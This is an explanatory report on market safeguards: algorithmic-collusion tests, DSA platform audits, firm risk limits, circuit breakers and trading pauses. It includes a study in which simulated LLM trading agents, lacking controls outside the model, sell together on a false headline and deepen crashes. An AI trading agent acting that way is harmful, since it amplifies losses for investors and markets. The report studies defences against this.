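The test can also pass a seller that should fail when the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, because it uses whichever plausible cost produces the least regret. If the hotel's cost were £40 a room, £100 would be as profitable on weekdays as £90, so a regulator who couldn't rule out £40 would have to pass the hotel. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in a simulation with Q-learning sellers. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would have failed at the true cost but passed at the assumed one. The regulator can fix this by investigating costs, but then the test no longer runs on pricing data alone, which is part of its appeal.

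In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose testing the program directly instead of reading its records. The auditor freezes the sellers' programs and finds the price each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. The results form a map from each pair of prices to the next. In their simplest game, with three prices and nine possible pairs, competitive programs go straight to the low price from any pair. In a typical collusive case, seven of the nine pairs lead to a round of punishment at the low price and then back to the high one.

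This method needs no information about costs or demand, and it covers situations that never arose in the market. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, the three best measures of the map's shape correlated at 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the profits were. These correlations are strong enough to choose whom to investigate, but too weak to establish collusion. The measures also miss sellers who punish a price cut by staying at the low price forever, because most of the map then looks competitive.

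Lawmakers have mostly restricted the information that pricing programs can share instead. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that a complete ban would be self-defeating. They prove that, for a broad class of programs, learning that fully uses the available information can't always avoid creating valuable information for the participants. A rule against all such information would therefore also prohibit programs that are learning to compete. The theorem concerns specially constructed games, so it doesn't rule out narrower bans, such as one on sharing confidential rents.

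### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The platform pays for the audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to one. Nineteen companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the audits had gaps in coverage and that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or assess risks to society, especially those from recommenders. The platforms themselves supplied some of the benchmarks for compliance.

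Checking is difficult partly because some rules are hard to test. An auditor could test the ban on profiling fairly easily, by giving two accounts very different histories, switching both to the feed without profiling, and comparing what they see. If the feeds differ and nothing else can explain it, the platform has broken the rule. If they match, the result covers only those two accounts. But the Act also requires platforms to assess risks to elections and fundamental rights. Comparing feeds can't show whether a platform has done that well, and the auditor has to decide what the duty means before checking whether the platform has met it.

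Platforms can also change auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical, including about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO for the next round, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The change doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient report, but an auditor who expects to lose a client over criticism has a reason to be lenient. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence for a modeller than a test that outsiders can repeat.

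### Does the model have the same limit?

A firm's own documents are an unreliable guide to its limits. Knight's compliance staff wrote a description of the firm's controls, but an early version left out a trading group that sent a large share of the firm's orders, and they added another important desk only in July 2012. Their first review confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended but did not cover what would happen if the router failed.

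Trading records are better evidence, but only if they include orders that reached the limit. Suppose a firm says it blocks orders above £10 million, and its log holds a million orders, all below £5 million. That log would look the same if the limit were hard, if traders could dismiss it as a warning, or if it didn't exist. The modeller should ask for the rejected orders, or ask the firm to send an order for £11 million through a copy of its live system with no connection to the market. The copy must include every server, since a test on any of Knight's seven updated servers would have found nothing wrong.

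If the firm refuses, the modeller can run the scenario once with the limit and once without it. The uncertainty matters only if the two outcomes differ substantially. In that case the modeller should report both, because the outcome depends on a control that nobody outside the firm has checked.

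## Whether limits on each actor protect the whole system

Regulators and researchers disagree about whether the market as a whole is safe when every firm has sensible limits and a thorough check confirms that they all work.

One side argues that a system is safe if every actor in it respects sound limits. The argument works best for limits on quantities, because the individual limits add up to a limit on the total. If each of 400 traders can hold at most 300 shares and none can sell borrowed shares, together they can't dump more than 120,000. The disasters at Knight and Citigroup also support this side, because each began at a single firm, where better controls would have contained it.

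Critics reply that limits can make actors all sell at the same point, or change how actors behave before they reach their limits. This objection applies mainly to limits that depend on the price. A trader who obeys such a limit may have to sell, which moves the price and can push the next trader past their own limit.

### Three funds with the same loss limit

Three funds each hold a million shares in the same company, now priced at £98. They paid £100, £99 and £98 a share, and each must sell everything once the price is 5% below what it paid. Their triggers are therefore £95, £94.05 and £93.10. Each fund's sale lowers the price by £1.50.

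| Event | Price afterwards |
|---|---|
| Bad news | £95.00 |
| The first fund sells | £93.50 |
| The second fund sells | £92.00 |
| The third fund sells | £90.50 |

A £3 fall has grown to £7.50, although every fund followed its rule. The third fund would have lost about 3% if the others had kept their shares. Instead it had to sell at prices between £92 and £90.50, losing about 7%.

The triggers are 95p apart, so the chain continues only if each sale lowers the price by at least that much. In a deeper market, where a sale lowered the price by only 80p, the first sale would leave it at £94.20 and the second fund wouldn't have to sell. Stricter limits make the problem worse. With a loss limit of 3%, the first fund sells at £97, so a fall of only £1 starts the chain and the price ends at £92.50.

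If a fund that reached its limit had to stop trading instead of selling, the price would stay at £95. But the fund would keep its shares and could lose much more if the news got worse, which is what its managers wanted the limit to prevent. So the rule that best protects one fund does not always best protect the market.

### Hundreds of LLM traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven designs had released code, and none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once its loss reaches a set size) outside the model. One release, QuantAgent, lacked both the stop-loss and the risk agent described in its paper. These designs are research prototypes, and none of the released code could send an order to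 a broker. The audit is therefore a warning to firms that build on them, but it doesn't show what banks use.

To find out what harm the missing controls might allow, Wang and Saxena asked three language models what they would do with a holding of 300 shares in 108 market situations. When a false headline reported bad news about the company, all three usually sold everything. They differed when only the price had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded, DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought.

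Simulated agents then followed these measured responses for an hour in a market for one share, worth $100. Each agent decided every four minutes, about as long as one of the published designs took to make a decision. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 agents based on DeepSeek.

| Agents and controls | False headline | Large sale by another trader | Crash like that of 2010 |
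|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Both the model and the number of agents mattered. Agents based on Luna did just as much damage after the headline, but they added nothing to the other two falls because they didn't react to prices.

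The 400 agents held 120,000 shares, as many as the other trader sold in the large sale. The market absorbed that sale over ten minutes with a fall of 2.6%, but the agents sold within about four minutes of the headline and the price fell by 9.6%. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100. They would therefore absorb the large sale's 200 shares a second at about $97.50, but the agents' 500 a second only at about $93.75. The simulated price fell further than that, partly because each order moved it more when trading was turbulent. A cap on each agent's holding limits the total they can sell, but it does not stop them all selling at once.

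Spreading out the decisions helped less when there were more agents. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100% before the decisions were spread out. With 600 agents, it caused a fall of that size in 97% of runs.

Both controls worked outside the language model. The automatic halt froze an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position, but didn't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, repeating the three-fund example on a larger scale. Adding the automatic halt didn't prevent the 2010-style crash, because the stop-loss orders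 bypassed it.

These results support part of each side's case. Controls on individual agents removed nearly all the extra damage without making the agents more varied or coordinating them. But a loss limit with the same threshold destroyed the market when it forced agents to sell. A modeller who records only a 3% loss limit leaves out the most important part of the rule, which is what the agent must do when it reaches the limit.

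Conditions in the simulation are also more favorable to halts than those in a real market. The other traders correctly value the share at $100 and keep buying whenever the price is below that. In 2010, by contrast, firms' own automatic pauses took buyers out of the market. If the 400 agents had been market makers, freezing them all at once could have deepened the fall. The agents also had no information about the halt, so they had no reason to sell before it started.

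A halt could trap investors when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held their shares. With both controls, the price settled close to the new value. The automatic halt also caused occasional false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, whose own trades moved the price more, 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced the false alarms and still gave most of the protection.

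### Why the exchange's pause never started

US exchanges have a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down for sudden moves in single stocks. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added the rule to their market, but it never paused trading in 300 runs of the false headline with 200 or 400 agents.

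This happens because the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, and the bottom of the band is $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the band, whereas a sudden drop to $92 would have reached it at $95. A steady decline reaches the band only if it is faster than about 2% a minute.

In the faster, 2010-style crash, the rule did pause trading about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without the agents.

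The threshold and the period it covers therefore have to fit the speed of the crash. Mizuta and Yagi (2023) tested this in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, using a simulated market with 1,000 traders and a share worth 10,000. For a while, some orders turn into mistaken sales, and the falling price then triggers stop-loss orders. A price limit moves any order outside the permitted range to the edge of the range, while a circuit breaker stops all orders for a time. Both compare the current price with the price a fixed number of steps earlier. Mizuta and Yagi ran each of 35 settings 100 times, and four of those settings illustrate the pattern.

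| Permitted move | Over how many steps | Average fall with a price limit | Average fall with a circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20.5% | 20.4% |

In the last row, neither rule did anything useful. The crash moved the price by about 2.6% in 5,000 steps, so the price change hardly ever reached a 5% limit.

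The circuit breaker did better than the price limit in the second and third rows because the price limit left orders behind. It moved any sell order priced below the limit up to the limit, where the order waited for up to 10,000 steps. If the limit moved down before those orders expired, more piled up at each lower limit. To recover, the price had to rise through all of them. In two of the 35 settings, the price limit produced a slightly deeper fall than a limit too loose to have any effect.

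Mizuta and Yagi prefer circuit breakers only for falls that start with mistaken orders in a single stock. This restriction is sensible because the mistaken orders in their model eventually stop, and a halt uses up some of the time until they do. A halt after real bad news has no such advantage. The traders in their model, like those in Wang and Saxena's, don't know that a halt is coming.

### Selling before the halt

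Real traders do know about such limits. China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

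Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) explain how this could happen in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy extra shares from pessimistic ones. The optimists can carry this debt as long as they can sell whenever the price falls. They can't sell once the circuit breaker closes the market, so they have to reduce their debt beforehand, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy the shares. This becomes more urgent as the price nears the threshold. The circuit breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile. It also makes the market more likely to reach the threshold, which is known as the magnet effect.

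For example, a fund with £20 million of its own money and £100 million of shares can survive any fall of less than 20%. If its managers fear that shares could drop by 25% before they can trade again, the most they can safely hold is £80 million, because a quarter of that is £20 million. They therefore have to sell £20 million of shares before the market closes, and this precaution brings the closure nearer.

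The theory fits what happened in China, but two days of trading can't confirm it. Chinese shares had been falling for other reasons, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the rule. The two thresholds were unusually close together. When trading resumed after the 5% pause, a further fall of two percentage points would leave investors unable to trade until the next day. The equivalent US rule pauses trading at 7% and again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%. In March 2020 American shares reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second. This is some evidence for wider spacing, although differences in the investors and the crisis may also explain it.

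Other evidence from China is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports that the longer a stock stayed hard to trade, the more shares investors offered for sale, and treats this as confirmation of the magnet effect. But heavy selling can also make a stock hard to trade, so the pattern doesn't establish which came first. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) used detailed intraday records to study daily price limits on individual stocks. It found the opposite of a magnet effect before stocks hit their limits, and this calming effect was stronger when prices were falling than when they were rising.

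Each finding could be true of a different kind of rule. A daily price limit on one stock still allows trades at the limit price, and an investor who needs cash can sell something else. A market-wide closure removes both options, which gives investors a stronger reason to sell early.

### Limits that never bind

A limit can also change trading when nobody anticipates it. In their study of price controls, Gode and Sunder put a ceiling of 47 on a market of random traders whose equilibrium price was 46.5. The average price dropped from 46.5 to 45.01, although standard theory says a ceiling above the equilibrium should make no difference.

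The traders had no memory and no information about the ceiling, so strategy can't explain the drop in prices. Without the ceiling, prices scattered evenly on both sides of 46.5. The ceiling ruled out trades above 47, so the average of the remaining prices was lower. Prices fell the most in the early trades of each period. Total gains from trade hardly changed, but some of the sellers' profit went to the buyers.

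Earlier laboratory markets with human traders first moved in the same direction, but the effect disappeared once they had traded repeatedly under the same conditions. This suggests that a limit that looks harmless has the most effect when a market is out of balance, as in a crash.

The result also calls for caution in looking for a magnet effect, because a change in prices near a limit could come from traders rushing to sell or from the orders that the limit removes. A modeller can separate the two by first running the same limit with random traders. Only the part of the change that random traders don't reproduce needs an explanation based on what traders expect.

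### When pauses help

The usual defence of a halt is that it gives brokers time to reach their clients, collect extra money from those who have borrowed and confirm that everybody can still pay, according to the review *Critical Market Crashes*. A halt also reminds investors that a market can absorb only so much selling at once. But the review questions whether halts reliably prevent crashes. In 1987 France, Switzerland and Israel all had strict circuit breakers, and their losses were among the largest. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, especially as a country with turbulent markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

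The single-stock trading pauses that US exchanges introduced after 2010 provide better evidence because there have been many of them. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared Nasdaq stocks that were paused with similar ones that weren't. Pauses tended to interrupt a run of rising or falling prices and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between bids and asks were higher afterwards. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. These findings support pauses as a chance for people to reconsider a price, which is a more modest benefit than regulators usually claim.

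Pauses in single stocks can also interfere with one another by removing information that the rest of the market needs. SEC staff counted 1,278 Limit Up-Limit Down pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015. Market makers keep an exchange-traded fund's price in line with the shares it owns. Each pause followed its rule, but when some of those shares stopped trading, market makers could no longer be sure what the fund was worth, and several funds fell much further than their holdings.

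A trading pause seems most useful when prices fall for a temporary reason, such as a mistaken order, and trading in related assets pauses at the same time. It is least useful when investors urgently need cash and can see the pause coming.

### What a market-wide stop would have to specify

The Bank of England now treats interactions between agents as a risk in their own right. In its latest *Financial Stability Report*, of 26 November 2026, the Bank said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. It was also concerned that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every system worked as intended. The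 committee considered the use of such agents in the most important financial functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms give them more authority.

This supports those who doubt that individual limits are enough, but it is a judgment about risk rather than a measurement of it. It also does not describe what a collective safeguard would look like. In June, Breeden suggested guardrails that would restrict or halt all trading if "faulty AI models" caused a crash, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. A scenario that included such a stop would need to specify at least the following details.

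| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The measure that triggers it, and over what period | A threshold based on a recent average can miss a fall that takes four minutes |
| The traders it covers | Stopping market makers removes bids as well as sales |
| The orders it blocks | Stop-loss sales that bypass the halt can continue the crash |
| The markets it covers | Selling can move from shares to futures, or to another exchange |
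| Its length, and how trading restarts | Sell orders that build up during the stop may all arrive together |
| Who can start it, end it or grant exceptions | A person may be too slow to start it, but may be needed to end it |

A regulator applying the word "faulty" would also have to tell an error from a response to real news, which is the problem Hall raised. Wang and Saxena's controls avoided this problem by responding only to prices and positions. A stop aimed only at AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. Firms are still some way from making this possible. According to Business Quarter, they will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

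If a stop applies only to the agents, the people trading alongside them will know that a large group of buyers or sellers is about to leave the market, and some will trade on that knowledge. A scenario should therefore test each version of the stop twice, first with traders who don't know the rule and then with traders who do. If prices fall further in the second test, the stop is adding to the selling it was supposed to prevent, and the modeller can try a wider gap between thresholds or a shorter closure.

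The Bank could try this with real firms if it goes ahead with a stress test for AI. According to Claims Journal, this could be the next of its system-wide exercises, which examine how banks, insurers and funds affect one another instead of testing each separately. The current exercise, on private markets, is only the second and runs into 2027. Participants in an AI exercise could say what they would do if a stop aimed at AI agents were approaching. Their trading records can't show this, because the market-wide halts in China and the US applied to everyone.
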